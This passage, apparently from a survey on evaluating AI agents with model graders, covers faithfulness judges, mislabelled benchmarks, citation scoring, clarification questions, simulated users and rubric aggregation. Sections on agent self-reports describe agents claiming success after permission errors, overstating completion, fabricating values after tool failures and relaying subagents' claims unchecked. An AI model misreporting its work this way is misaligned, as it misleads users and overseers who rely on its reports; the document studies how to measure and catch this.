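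| Judge | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses failed (of 68) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 210 | 33 | 76% |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 183 | 46 | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 249 | 10 | 81% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of the candidates but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. A judge that passed every response would be 79% accurate. The developers sensibly chose by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses, and this favoured Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 with the new prompt. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 passed 22. GPT-5 also failed 69 responses that people considered grounded. If those people overlooked errors as the raters in Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks did, some of the 69 contain errors that GPT-5 correctly flagged.

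### Wrong and ambiguous labels in benchmarks

Seo and colleagues measured how common faulty labels are. They sampled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including 11 from LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection for testing whether a model can check a claim against a document. Four models checked every example. When at least one model disagreed with the dataset's label, three model judges assessed that model's reasoning. Human annotators then reviewed the 344 examples where the reasoning seemed sound. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). The model was clearly wrong in only 68 of the 344.

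Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, and the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. There may be more bad labels, since nobody reviewed examples on which all four models agreed with the dataset. But the annotators judged each case by reading a model's argument that the label was wrong, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model.

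FaithBench shows that specialists can disagree widely on hard cases. Its 660 summaries come from groups in which automatic detectors often disagreed. Most of the 11 annotators were experts in detecting unsupported content, yet their agreement (alpha) was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, alpha was 0.75 for the distinction between clearly consistent and clearly unacceptable summaries, and 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included.

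The best detector that Bao and colleagues tested in 2024 had a balanced accuracy of 58% on this set. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% for o3-mini with a prompting method called FaithJudge. The 58% figure was a poor measure of everyday performance because the set favoured summaries on which the detectors had already disagreed.

### Inference, rounding, common knowledge and lost hedges

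Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous examples by the main cause of the ambiguity:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect evidence | 38% | The document gives only part of a person's name, and the claim gives all of it |
| Vague or ambiguous wording | 30% | A key term has more than one meaning |
| Knowledge missing from the document | 20% | The claim calls Manchester United the "Red Devils" |
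| Numerical precision | 10% | The document has 1000.3, and the claim has 1000 |

Human raters therefore disagree about reasonable inferences, common knowledge and rounding. Inferences accounted for the largest share of disagreements here, but the shares also depend on how often each kind of claim occurs, so they don't show that people find a typical inference harder to judge than a typical rounded number.

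How an evaluation treats common knowledge can change which model appears most faithful. FaithBench labels an addition "benign" if the source doesn't contain it but general knowledge or logic supports it and readers would accept it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unacceptable content in 49% of its summaries in this hard benchmark, the fourth-lowest rate among ten models. Counting questionable and benign additions as well raised its rate to 84% and dropped it to joint seventh. Both counts are valid, so an evaluator has to choose one and tell the raters which to use.

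Less is known about lost hedges, as when "should reach you within five days" becomes "will reach you within five days". Seo and colleagues have no separate category for them. The nearest evidence is a comparison of graders with a person in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which checked claims made by AI search tools. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the criterion for overstatement more strictly. Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be more lenient. (A later section covers an experiment that overstates claims deliberately to see how graders respond.)

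Written rules can settle many of these cases in advance. A shop might accept "$40" for $39.96 in conversation but not in a refund confirmation, and might require the agent's reply to keep every "should" from the policy it restates. Cases where people still disagree under clear rules need different treatment, which a later section discusses.

### Long runs and claims about the agent's own actions

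A summary usually has one fixed source, but an agent's evidence is scattered over the run, and a later tool result can replace an earlier one. The grader therefore has to compare each claim with the latest relevant result the agent had when it made the claim. Suppose the refund tool returns "pending" at step 6 and a status check returns "processed" at step 14. If the agent tells the customer at step 15 that the shop has issued the refund, the claim is faithful, but a grader that finds only the result from step 6 will flag it. The same claim at step 8 would have been unfaithful, even though the refund later went through.

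Agents also make claims about what they have done. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of the mistakes agents make when not under attack, instructs annotators to judge an action separately from the agent's later report of it. If an agent with read-only access tries to edit a title, gets a permission error, and tells the user it changed the title, the attempt and the false report are separate errors at separate steps. Claiming success after a partial or unknown result also counts as a false report, for instance when only three of five files uploaded and the agent reports that all five did.

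*MCAIR* (2026) defines faithfulness using two yes-or-no judgments: whether the record supports that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. A report is unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies completion that the record doesn't support, so an agent that fails and admits it is faithful. This definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover false statements about anything other than completion, such as why a refund was late.

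Many false reports are less blatant than saying "issued" when the record shows "pending". In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 110 of these, the agent exaggerated how complete its work was. One agent updated a form and the server code behind it, saw the program build successfully, and reported that all changes were in place, although the form didn't cover the workflow the task required. In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. No single line of the record contradicts such a report, so the grader has to know what the task required and notice what is missing.

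*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When it did, the agents reported the failure honestly. When it doesn't, a grader that reads the same response may well make the same mistake as the agent, so tools that return explicit errors probably help both.

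*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users had described and found 679 cases (10.3%) in which an agent misrepresented its actions, compared with 52 (0.8%) in which it misrepresented its sources. Users may notice an unfinished job more readily than a bad citation, so the true ratio could be quite different. Code is a better check than a model-based grader when a claim concerns a database or a file, as with the false successes that Advani studied.

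### Citations in research reports

Each claim in a research agent's report should be traceable to a source. Evaluators commonly report citation recall, the share of claims that their cited sources support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Thakur and colleagues count partial support as one half. Suppose a report has three sentences. The first cites a source that partly supports it, the second cites a source that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing. Precision is (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, and recall is (0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.50.

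An agent can have low recall without inventing anything. In many research systems, some agents search and take notes while another, the orchestrator, writes the report, and content and citations can get lost at every handover. Hirsch and colleagues compare each sentence with the inputs of the agent that wrote it. If the inputs don't support the sentence, it counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the grader looks for three citation errors: the agent relied on material that had no citation, gave no citation itself, or omitted some of the citations needed. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, and only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations.

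An agent can pass a faithfulness test by accurately repeating another agent's mistake. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's acknowledgment that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Users care about the final report, not which agent went wrong, so Hirsch and colleagues also start with errors in that report and trace them back to the agent that introduced them.

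To validate the grader, two graduate students each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two students' labels had a kappa of 0.71 before settlement. The grader matched the settled labels on 76% of sentences (95% confidence interval about 63% to 86%), with a kappa of 0.62. Comparing the grader with settled labels favours it, so its shortfall relative to the students is probably larger than the two kappas suggest. Grader errors of this size probably don't explain a large difference, such as the error rates of 71% for AI-Q's note-taking agents and 31% for its orchestrator, but they may explain differences of a few points.

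Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found that the choice of claims matters too. At first, their experts picked five to eight central claims from each report, and these often differed from the claims the model judge had picked. In a follow-up, 15 researchers assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with the judge on 69% of verdicts about whether the sources fully supported a claim, and on 75% of verdicts about single citations. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge was more lenient. Some claims were hard for anyone to interpret, and without those from one system, Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations.

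Two other studies found much closer agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back each clinical claim with a verbatim quotation, and two annotators and a model judge labelled 70 claim-quotation pairs. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), three annotators checked a judge's classifications of citation failures in AI search, with 200 samples for each of five tasks.

| Study | What the raters compared | People with each other | Grader with people |
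|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | A claim and a quotation | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.81 and 0.86 |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Citations in search answers | Alpha at least 0.81 | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88, against the majority |
| Hirsch and colleagues | A sentence and all of an agent's inputs | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.62, against settled labels |
| Hwang and colleagues | A claim and excerpts from its sources | Not reported | 69% agreement |
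| Thakur and colleagues | A sentence and one cited passage | Not reported | 56% agreement, kappa about 0.33 |

The studies used different judges, labels and samples, so the table is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that short, specific evidence makes support easier to judge. The direction of the errors also varies, so an evaluator can't assume that a new grader will be too lenient. The judges in the studies by Hwang and Thakur were mostly more lenient than people, but in *Verifiable by Construction* the annotators rated support higher than the judge did in every disagreement.

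Requiring an agent to attach a quotation or tool result to each claim would save raters much of the work of searching for evidence, but it also lets the agent choose what they see. Hirsch and colleagues compared copied snippets with the full documents and found that 4% of the snippets in AI-Q, and 6% in a system called MS-Agent, had lost necessary context.

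## Clarification quality: whether the agent asks the right question at the right time

A faithfulness grader can compare a statement with the evidence behind it. It is harder to check whether an agent should have asked a question, because that depends on what the customer probably wanted and how much they would mind being asked. A single clarification score also tends to combine three judgements: whether the agent needed to ask, whether it asked a good question, and whether it used the answer.

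### Three judgements in one score

In the running example, a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order". Another customer with only one open order might write the same words:

| | The agent asks "Which order?" | The agent cancels without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Two open orders | Correct: the request is ambiguous | Missed question: it may cancel the wrong order |
| One open order | Needless question: the request is clear | Correct: there is nothing to ask |

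The table covers only the first judgement. If the agent asks the customer with two orders "Are you sure you want to cancel?", it was right to ask something, but the reply won't identify the order. If it asks "Which order?", hears "the lamp" and cancels the shoes, it needed to ask and asked well, but it didn't use the answer.

An agent can be good at deciding whether to ask a question but bad at choosing what to ask. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) trained a model to decide whether to ask, and scored this decision separately from the quality of the questions. On IN3, a benchmark of vague instructions, Qwen3-8B without this training chose correctly between asking and answering for 83% of queries, but another model judged that only 32% of its questions were about the right missing detail.

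Even the 83% is less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the queries in IN3 need a question. An agent that always asked would score 88%, slightly more than CLAIM's 87%. On the CLAMBER benchmark, where half the queries need a question, CLAIM's accuracy was 65%.

*A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025) evaluates an agent that asks questions to make vague supply-chain queries precise. A model judge gave its questions 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, but 13% of the dialogues didn't end with the query the simulated user had in mind. In one type of failure, the agent asked which month the user meant, received the reply "the upcoming summer month", and didn't follow up, although the reply could mean June, July or August.

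### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory uses the value of information to test whether an agent needed to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that applies this test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The assistant estimates the expected value of asking, hearing the answer and then acting, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading the question and replying. It asks only if the result is higher than the expected value of acting immediately.

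Here are some invented numbers for the two orders. Cancelling the right order is worth 10 points to the customer, cancelling the wrong one is worth −10, and reading and answering a question costs 1. From the conversation so far, the agent is 70% sure that the customer means the newer order. Its options are:

- Cancel the newer order now: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4.
- Ask "Which order?" and cancel the one the customer names: 10 − 1 = 9.
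- Ask "Are you sure?", hear "yes", and cancel the newer order: 4 − 1 = 3.

Asking "Which order?" is worthwhile because the answer raises the expected value by 6 points and asking subtracts only 1. Asking "Are you sure?" is worse than not asking, because it also subtracts 1 point but gives the agent no new information. Even "Which order?" would not be worthwhile if the agent were more than 95% sure. At 97%, for example, acting immediately would have an expected value of 9.4 points, which is higher than the expected value of asking first.

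The result also depends on whether the customer can correct the agent afterwards. Suppose the shop can reinstate a cancelled order at once, and we subtract 2 points if the customer has to point out the mistake. The expected value of acting immediately is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2), or 9.4, so the agent should act even though it has only a 70% chance of being right. A grader therefore needs information about whether the shop can undo a cancellation, which may not be in the conversation.

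A question can reduce uncertainty without being worth asking. If a customer asks whether "my order" is returnable and the same policy covers both of their orders, the agent doesn't need to know which one they mean. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this distinction on ambiguous factual questions by comparing their assistant with a version that valued any reduction in uncertainty about the user's intent. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, their assistant reached its best answer score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The other version asked up to 9 questions and never scored above 0.54. The scores are close, but the extra questions would annoy most users. In a second test, on planning household tasks around a user's preferences, their assistant satisfied about as many preferences as one that always asked, with roughly an eleventh of the questions.

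Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed the rule to steer an assistant, but an evaluator could also use it to define when a question is needed. Someone has to supply the numbers, however. In the factual test, messages were penalized only if they exceeded a word limit, typically 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, so short needless questions carried no penalty. But even a three-word question may harm a customer who writes "cancel my order" and puts their phone away, because the order will ship before they see the question. The probabilities also came from a language model's guesses about what the user might mean. The rule is still useful because evaluators who apply it must state their assumptions about the agent's uncertainty, the harm of a mistake and the burden of interrupting.

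### A prompt that scores silence and bad questions alike

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge to train an agent to ask better questions. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, the agent's question, and five qualities to consider: relevance, precision and clarity, specificity, logical connection to the earlier conversation, and constructiveness. The judge must reply with only a digit, which is 1 for a high-quality question and 0 for a low-quality question or no question at all.

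In the shop, an agent that correctly cancels a customer's only order without asking would get 0, the same score as an agent that picks one of two orders at random or one that asks a confusing question. A needless but well-worded question could get 1, because the judge's prompt has no criterion for whether the agent needed to ask.

Averaging these scores can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose 20 of 100 customers have two open orders. An agent that asks those 20 a good question and serves the other 80 without asking averages 0.20, while an agent that asks all 100 a well-worded question could average 1.00.

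The prompt makes more sense in the setting Acikgoz and colleagues wrote it for. They gave rewards at points in synthetic dialogues where annotations marked a question as necessary, so not asking was a mistake. Training raised the agent's success rate from 26% to 46% and shortened the average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the agent doesn't seem to have learned to ask too many questions. But they acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions and could encourage them in other settings. They also report no comparison between the judge and human raters.

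To score ordinary runs, an evaluator should collect the three judgements separately. The grader first decides, for every run, whether the agent needed to ask. It judges the question only if the agent asked one, and the use of the answer only if the user gave one. Where a judgement doesn't apply, the grader should record "not applicable" instead of 0. The evaluator can then report how often the agent asked when it needed to and how often it didn't ask when it had no need to, so an agent that always asks or never asks will do badly on one of the two rates.

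### Comparisons with human raters

Of these studies, *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) tests a grader of questions most directly. Its agent answers questions about photographs that lack some context. For example, the answer to "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?" depends on the country. The agent asked whether the road was two-way, which was relevant but did not identify the country, and then gave an unjustified answer. The automatic grader counts a clarifying question as successful if the reply changes the agent's final answer.

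Cao and colleagues rated the questions themselves for 30% of the test set, or about 12 photographs, with questions from three models under three methods. They gave 0 if a question didn't resolve the ambiguity, 0.5 if it partly did and 1 if it fully did. The grader agreed with them on 84% of questions, a kappa of 0.66. However, the average scores differ greatly for the weakest combination of model and method:

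| Method | InternVL3-2B: grader | InternVL3-2B: people | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: grader | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Training on example questions | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Further training by reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The grader's averages cover the whole test set and the human averages cover only the sample, but the gap between 0.48 and 0.10 is too large for chance alone to explain. One likely reason is that a reply can change an answer without improving it. For the smaller model, the total gain from training is 0.21 by the grader's scores and 0.58 by the human ratings.

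Cao and colleagues also checked a separate grader, GPT-4o, which judged whether the agent's final answers were correct. It agreed with their ratings on about 82% of a sample, and most of the disagreements arose because GPT-4o was more literal. It rejected "1010" as a 24-hour time because the colon was missing, and it rejected a sensible guess about which person in a photograph was the boss because the image contained no proof. GPT-4o was mostly more lenient than people when it judged citations for Thakur and colleagues, so the same model's strictness can vary by task.

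Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared human judgments with those of a grader of final answers. Their annotators read pairs of conversations that began with the same ambiguous question, and chose the better final answer or called the two equal. They called 39 of the 96 comparisons equal. In the other 57, their preference matched the grader's ranking 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). This is better than chance, but it is weak evidence of how well the grader judges clarifying questions, since an agent can ask several needless questions and still reach a good answer.

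An agent may not need to ask a question to give a good final answer. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. The grader didn't penalize long answers, and with this model, answering immediately outscored every method that could ask questions. Covering every interpretation may suit a search engine, but it doesn't work when an agent has to act on only one, such as when a user with two orders asks it to cancel "my order".

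Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare CLAIM's responses with those of other models, and asked three experts and a group of general users to do the same. Each assessed 100 examples per rival model, with ties allowed. In both the GPT-5 and human judgments, CLAIM won more often than it lost against most rivals, and ties were more common against the stronger ones. But Yang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 and the people chose the same winner on the same example. Two raters who each prefer CLAIM in 60 of 100 examples might both prefer it in only 20 of them.

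Zhao and colleagues checked their judge on one quality, whether the agent had tried to obtain every missing detail. One of them scored 50 dialogues, and these scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87. That is high, but this is probably the easiest part of clarification to judge, because a rater can check it against a list of required details, such as a date or a site. The result may not extend to whether a question was well timed.

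None of these studies reports how well people agree on whether an agent needed to ask for clarification. Yang and colleagues tried to label this automatically, and their results suggest that it is difficult. They used two methods. In the first, they had five models answer a query and flagged it as unclear if the answers differed enough in meaning. In the second, they asked a model whether the query lacked essential information. The two methods disagreed on 28% of queries in IN3, 37% in CLAMBER and 47% in a third benchmark. On the training data they disagreed on 52%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Yang and colleagues had another model settle these disagreements, so that model decided the labels for just over half of the training data.

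### Why people disagree about questions

People probably disagree about clarification more than about faithfulness, although none of these studies measures both. One reason is that two raters can apply the rule correctly and still reach different answers, because they differ in how much they mind an interruption. In the example with two orders, a rater who deducts 1 point for a question would want the agent to ask. A rater who deducts 7 would value asking at 3 and acting at 4, and would want the agent to act.

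Raters also differ in what they know about the user. Someone who has worked on the shop's support team may know that customers nearly always mean their latest order, which could raise the example's 70% to over 95%. A rater without that experience would consider the question necessary. Evaluators can reduce this disagreement by giving raters the customer's history and any relevant statistics, provided the agent had them too.

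Hindsight can also distort these judgements. If the agent guesses and cancels the right order, a rater who knows this may decide that it didn't need to ask. If an agent that was 97% sure turns out to be wrong, a rater may blame it for not asking, even though that decision was reasonable. When Cao and colleagues rated questions in *Clarify or Answer*, they could see the reference question and the final answer. This probably made it easier to recognize what was missing, but the agent had neither when it chose its question.

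To limit hindsight bias, an evaluator can reveal the run in stages. The rater first sees everything up to the point where the agent asked or acted, and decides whether the agent needed to ask. The rater then sees the question and judges it, and finally sees the user's reply and the rest of the run. A model grader can follow the same order in separate calls.

Even complete knowledge of the user's intention doesn't remove disagreement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues told eight people exactly what a user had meant and asked whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. On ten conversations that all eight judged, they were unanimous about six. Two others split 5–3, one split 6–2 and one split 4–4. (A later section discusses how to use such splits.)

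### Errors from simulated users

In automated tests, another language model usually plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The evaluator gives this simulated user an intention hidden from the agent, such as cancelling the older of two orders. If the simulated user mistakenly replies "the newer one", a good agent will cancel the wrong order and fail the test. A grader that reads the conversation may pass the agent, while a check of the database fails it. Neither result shows that the simulated user caused the error.

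Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured this kind of error. Their simulated user, run on GPT-4o-mini, decided whether to accept the assistant's answer or ask for another attempt. They compared its decisions with those of people playing the same user:

| | Simulated user accepts | Simulated user rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| People reject | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 71 | 18 | 89 |

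The overall agreement of 81% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37. People agreed with 90% of the simulated user's acceptances but only 44% of its rejections. Each mistaken rejection prolongs the conversation and makes the agent appear to need more help than it does. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found six disputed rejections in which the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the user's intended meaning, so the people may have been too lenient.

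Simulated users can also be unrealistically helpful, which can hide differences between agents. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a less attentive simulated user that sometimes replied "I don't remember exactly" or something similar. As these replies became more frequent, agents using a standard step-by-step prompting method gave worse answers, while the value-of-information assistant still performed well.

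In *Clarify or Answer*, GPT-4o simulates the user by inventing a plausible reply based on the photograph, such as "In Greece" when the agent asks where someone is making a gesture. The simulated user has no fixed intention, so the correct final answer can depend on that reply, and two agents that ask the same question may have to give different answers.

The risk of shared errors is greater when one model fills several roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the agent, the simulated user and the judge in Zhao and colleagues' study, and Claude Sonnet 4 was both the simulated user and the judge in Acikgoz and colleagues' study. If an agent's question is unclear to people but the model interprets it as intended, the simulated user will answer it without difficulty and the judge may rate it as clear. After a pilot of 20 dialogues, Zhao and colleagues revised their simulated user's instructions until it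 behaved as they wanted, but don't report how often it still made mistakes.

Evaluators should have people check a sample of the simulated user's replies against its hidden intention, separately from the agent's work. If a reply contradicts the intention, the evaluator should repeat the run or exclude it, and report how often this happened.

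## Rubric conformance: from a single criterion to a whole run

Most of an agent's work is easier to judge one rubric criterion at a time than as a whole. But a grader that is right about nearly every criterion can still be wrong about many runs, depending on how the evaluator combines the verdicts.

### Turning an aim into criteria

Suppose the shop wants its agent to "handle cancellations properly". Raters could interpret this in many ways, so the shop might replace it with four criteria:

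- The agent checked the customer's identity before issuing a refund.
- It cancelled the order the customer meant, and no other.
- It refunded the price of that order.
- Its final message gave the refund's status as the tool reported it.

Each criterion specifies the evidence the grader should check, such as the sequence of tool calls. But the criteria overlap. If the agent cancels the wrong order, it will probably also refund the wrong amount, so it fails two criteria for one mistake.

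HealthBench and PaperBench, both from 2025, and the later ProfBench helped make this approach common. Their model graders use written criteria to check answers to medical questions, attempts to reproduce research papers, and professional reports. *OSWorld-Pro* adapts the idea to 305 computer tasks. The criteria for each task are a sequence of subgoals, 9.2 on average, and the agent must complete each one before it can attempt the next. An agent that gets stuck on the third of nine subgoals therefore gets credit for only two, even if it could have done the other six.

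*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates criteria about the agent's actions from criteria about the user's wishes. Its tasks are deliberately incomplete requests to a phone agent, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". One criterion is whether the agent made a reservation. Others are whether it chose the right restaurant, which it can infer from the user's past bookings, and the right time and party size, which it can learn only by asking. Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria about actions but only 69.4% of those about the user's wishes, and it met every criterion on 47.7% of tasks.

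Where possible, the task designers also chose a correct answer that differed from the app's default. If the app defaults to a table for two and that is what the user wants, an agent that never considered the party size will meet the criterion by luck.

A rubric can't penalize behaviour that it doesn't mention. When Ning and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 to clear up ambiguities before starting, its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. A rubric that scored only the outcome would show only the improvement, so the benchmark reports unnecessary questions separately.

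Criteria can also be wrong. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write phone tasks and their rubrics, then had people carry out every task by hand. Of the 175 candidate tasks, 44 needed correction. Some involved flight routes that didn't exist, and some criteria referred to states that the app could never reach, so a grader that applied them perfectly would fail every agent.

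How easily a grader can apply a criterion depends on what the criterion asks. Jang and colleagues compared their grader with people on about 1,090 criteria:

| What the criterion concerns | Number of criteria | Grader and person disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping or selecting something | 27 | 0% |
| Opening an app | 270 | 11.5% |
| Sending or confirming something | 127 | 11.8% |
| Reporting an answer | 166 | 15.1% |
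| Other questions of meaning | 289 | 15.6% |

The grader seems to do best on simple visible actions, but 27 criteria are too few to support Jang and colleagues' claim that it is "perfectly reliable" on them. A grader with a true error rate of 10% would still make no errors on 27 criteria about 6% of the time. The difference between the other rows is small, so rewriting a criterion to concern a visible action may help less than hoped.

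### How errors on criteria affect the verdict on a run

If a rubric has ten criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, it judges all ten correctly in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right in 95% of runs, it would need about 99.5% accuracy on each criterion.

The effect on the final verdict depends on the scoring rule. This table shows how often the same grader would pass a run under the strict rule and under a threshold of seven criteria:

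| Criteria the run really meets | Passes if all ten are required | Passes if seven are required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 3% | 99% |
| 7 | Under 0.1% | 74% |
| 6 | Under 0.1% | 14% |

Under the strict rule, nearly all the wrong verdicts are perfect runs marked as failing. A run that breaks one criterion passes only if the grader misses that fault and judges the other nine criteria correctly. If an agent does everything right in half of its runs and breaks one criterion in the other half, its reported pass rate is about 32% instead of 50%. Under the threshold rule, the wrong verdicts affect runs that meet six or seven criteria rather than perfect runs.

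An evaluator can instead report the average share of criteria that runs meet. This is less sensitive to single grading errors, but it slightly shrinks the differences between agents. With the same grader, a perfect run scores 95% on average, and a run that meets half of the criteria scores 50%. The average also measures something different from the pass rate, since a run can meet most of the criteria for a refund task without the customer getting the refund. In the study by Jang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 with access to a text description of the screen met 81% of the criteria but passed only 52% of the tasks.

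When a rubric assigns weights, the grader's errors on heavily weighted criteria affect the score more. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for an accurate explanation and 1 point for each of five simple actions. The grader judges the explanation correctly 80% of the time and each action correctly 99% of the time. Its average accuracy across the six criteria is 96%, but weighted by points, it is 89.5%. An evaluator who scores agents with weights should therefore report the grader's accuracy with the same weights.

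In practice, graders' errors are rarely independent. A grader that overlooks one screenshot may misjudge every criterion that depends on it. At the extreme, a grader with the 5% error rate per criterion from the ten-criterion example would make all its errors in the same 5% of runs and judge the other 95% correctly.

Two studies measured agreement with people both on single criteria and on whole runs. The third column is a calculation of how often the grader would match a person on every criterion if its disagreements were independent:

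| Study | Agreement on single criteria | Runs with every criterion matched, if independent | Agreement on the verdict for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, about 5 criteria per run | 95.7% | 80% | 97.0% |
| Jang and colleagues, about 8.5 criteria per run | 86% | 28% | 89% |

In both studies, agreement on the verdict is far higher than we would expect if errors on different criteria were independent. One likely reason is that errors cluster. Another is that many of these runs really failed, and once a run has failed one criterion, a mistake about another doesn't change the verdict. In the study by Jang and colleagues, the grader also gave an overall verdict directly, so a doubtful answer on a minor criterion didn't automatically fail the run.

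High agreement on whole runs can therefore hide frequent errors on individual criteria. An evaluator who wants only a pass rate can tolerate these errors, but they can mislead a developer who uses the criteria to decide what to fix. The problem also grows as agents improve, because more runs then meet every criterion, and the grader can fail such a run by wrongly marking a single criterion as unmet.

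### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

An evaluator can give the grader one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. With ten criteria, the grader must process the run ten times if each has a separate call, which is expensive when the run includes hundreds of screenshots. In a single call, the score for one criterion may influence the next, and the grader may check each criterion less closely.

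The strongest result for separate graders comes from *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Each grader assessed one aspect of a run, such as whether the agent chose suitable tools, called them correctly or followed its own plan. The graders received the agents' messages and tool results, with repeated text removed. Experts had marked 281 errors in 59 runs by research agents. Six separate graders together found 95% of these errors, while a single all-purpose grader found 55%. The gap was widest for minor errors, of which the separate graders found 81% and the single grader at most 30%.

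However, the comparison favours the separate graders in several ways. Jia and colleagues assigned each error to every aspect it concerned, about two on average, so two graders could catch a typical error. More graders also raise more false alarms. Only 37% of the errors that the plan-quality grader reported matched ones the experts had marked, compared with 88% for the tool-calling grader. These figures are probably too low, because some of the unmatched reports were real errors that the experts had missed. But Jia and colleagues don't compare the six graders' total false alarms with the single grader's.

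The 95% also depends on having people decide whether a grader had "found" an error. When a model decided instead, the tool-calling grader's success rate fell from 97% to 79% with the same prompt. Most of the team work at Snowflake, whose commercial data agent was one of the systems they evaluated. Separate graders probably do find more errors than a single grader, given how large the measured advantage is, but its exact size is uncertain.

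*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* reports a contrary result for a method in which a model splits the task into subgoals and checks each one against a few neighbouring screenshots. A simple grader that saw screenshots from the whole run and gave one verdict was more accurate with all five models tested, by 3 to 13 percentage points. This doesn't show that separate criteria are harmful, since the model may have written poor subgoals, and the short window could have left out evidence a subgoal needed.

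Splitting a run into steps can cause a different problem, because the grader can wrongly accept a criterion at any step. Jang and colleagues compared a grader that saw the whole run with one that saw a single step at a time and counted a criterion as met if it seemed met at any step. If such a step-by-step grader wrongly accepts an unmet criterion at 1% of steps, it has about a 40% chance of accepting it at least once over 50 independent steps. Consistent with this, the step-by-step grader accepted 188 criteria that people rejected, compared with 79 for the whole-run grader. It also agreed less with people on whole runs, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.77.

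None of these studies gave the same model the same criteria and evidence in both formats, so they don't settle which is better. An evaluator with human labels can test both on their own runs. A sensible compromise is to group criteria that depend on the same evidence and give a separate call to any criterion the grader often gets wrong.

### What graders of whole runs see

Many benchmarks report only whether a run succeeded. The studies below compared model graders with people on whole runs, except for *OSWorld-Pro*, whose figures concern subgoals:

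| Study | What the grader saw | Grader with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web agents (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*) | The agent's reasoning and actions, and the final page | 70% of its passes were correct, and it found 83% of successes | 89% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Actions and 48 screenshots | 91% | 88% |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | The conversation, images, tool calls and results | 86%, kappa 0.71 | 89%, kappa 0.78 |
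| Jang and colleagues | All screenshots, the actions and the final answer | 89%, kappa 0.77 | Not measured |
| Ning and colleagues | Screenshots, actions, the final answer, and the user's hidden wishes | 97%, kappa 0.94 | Not given |
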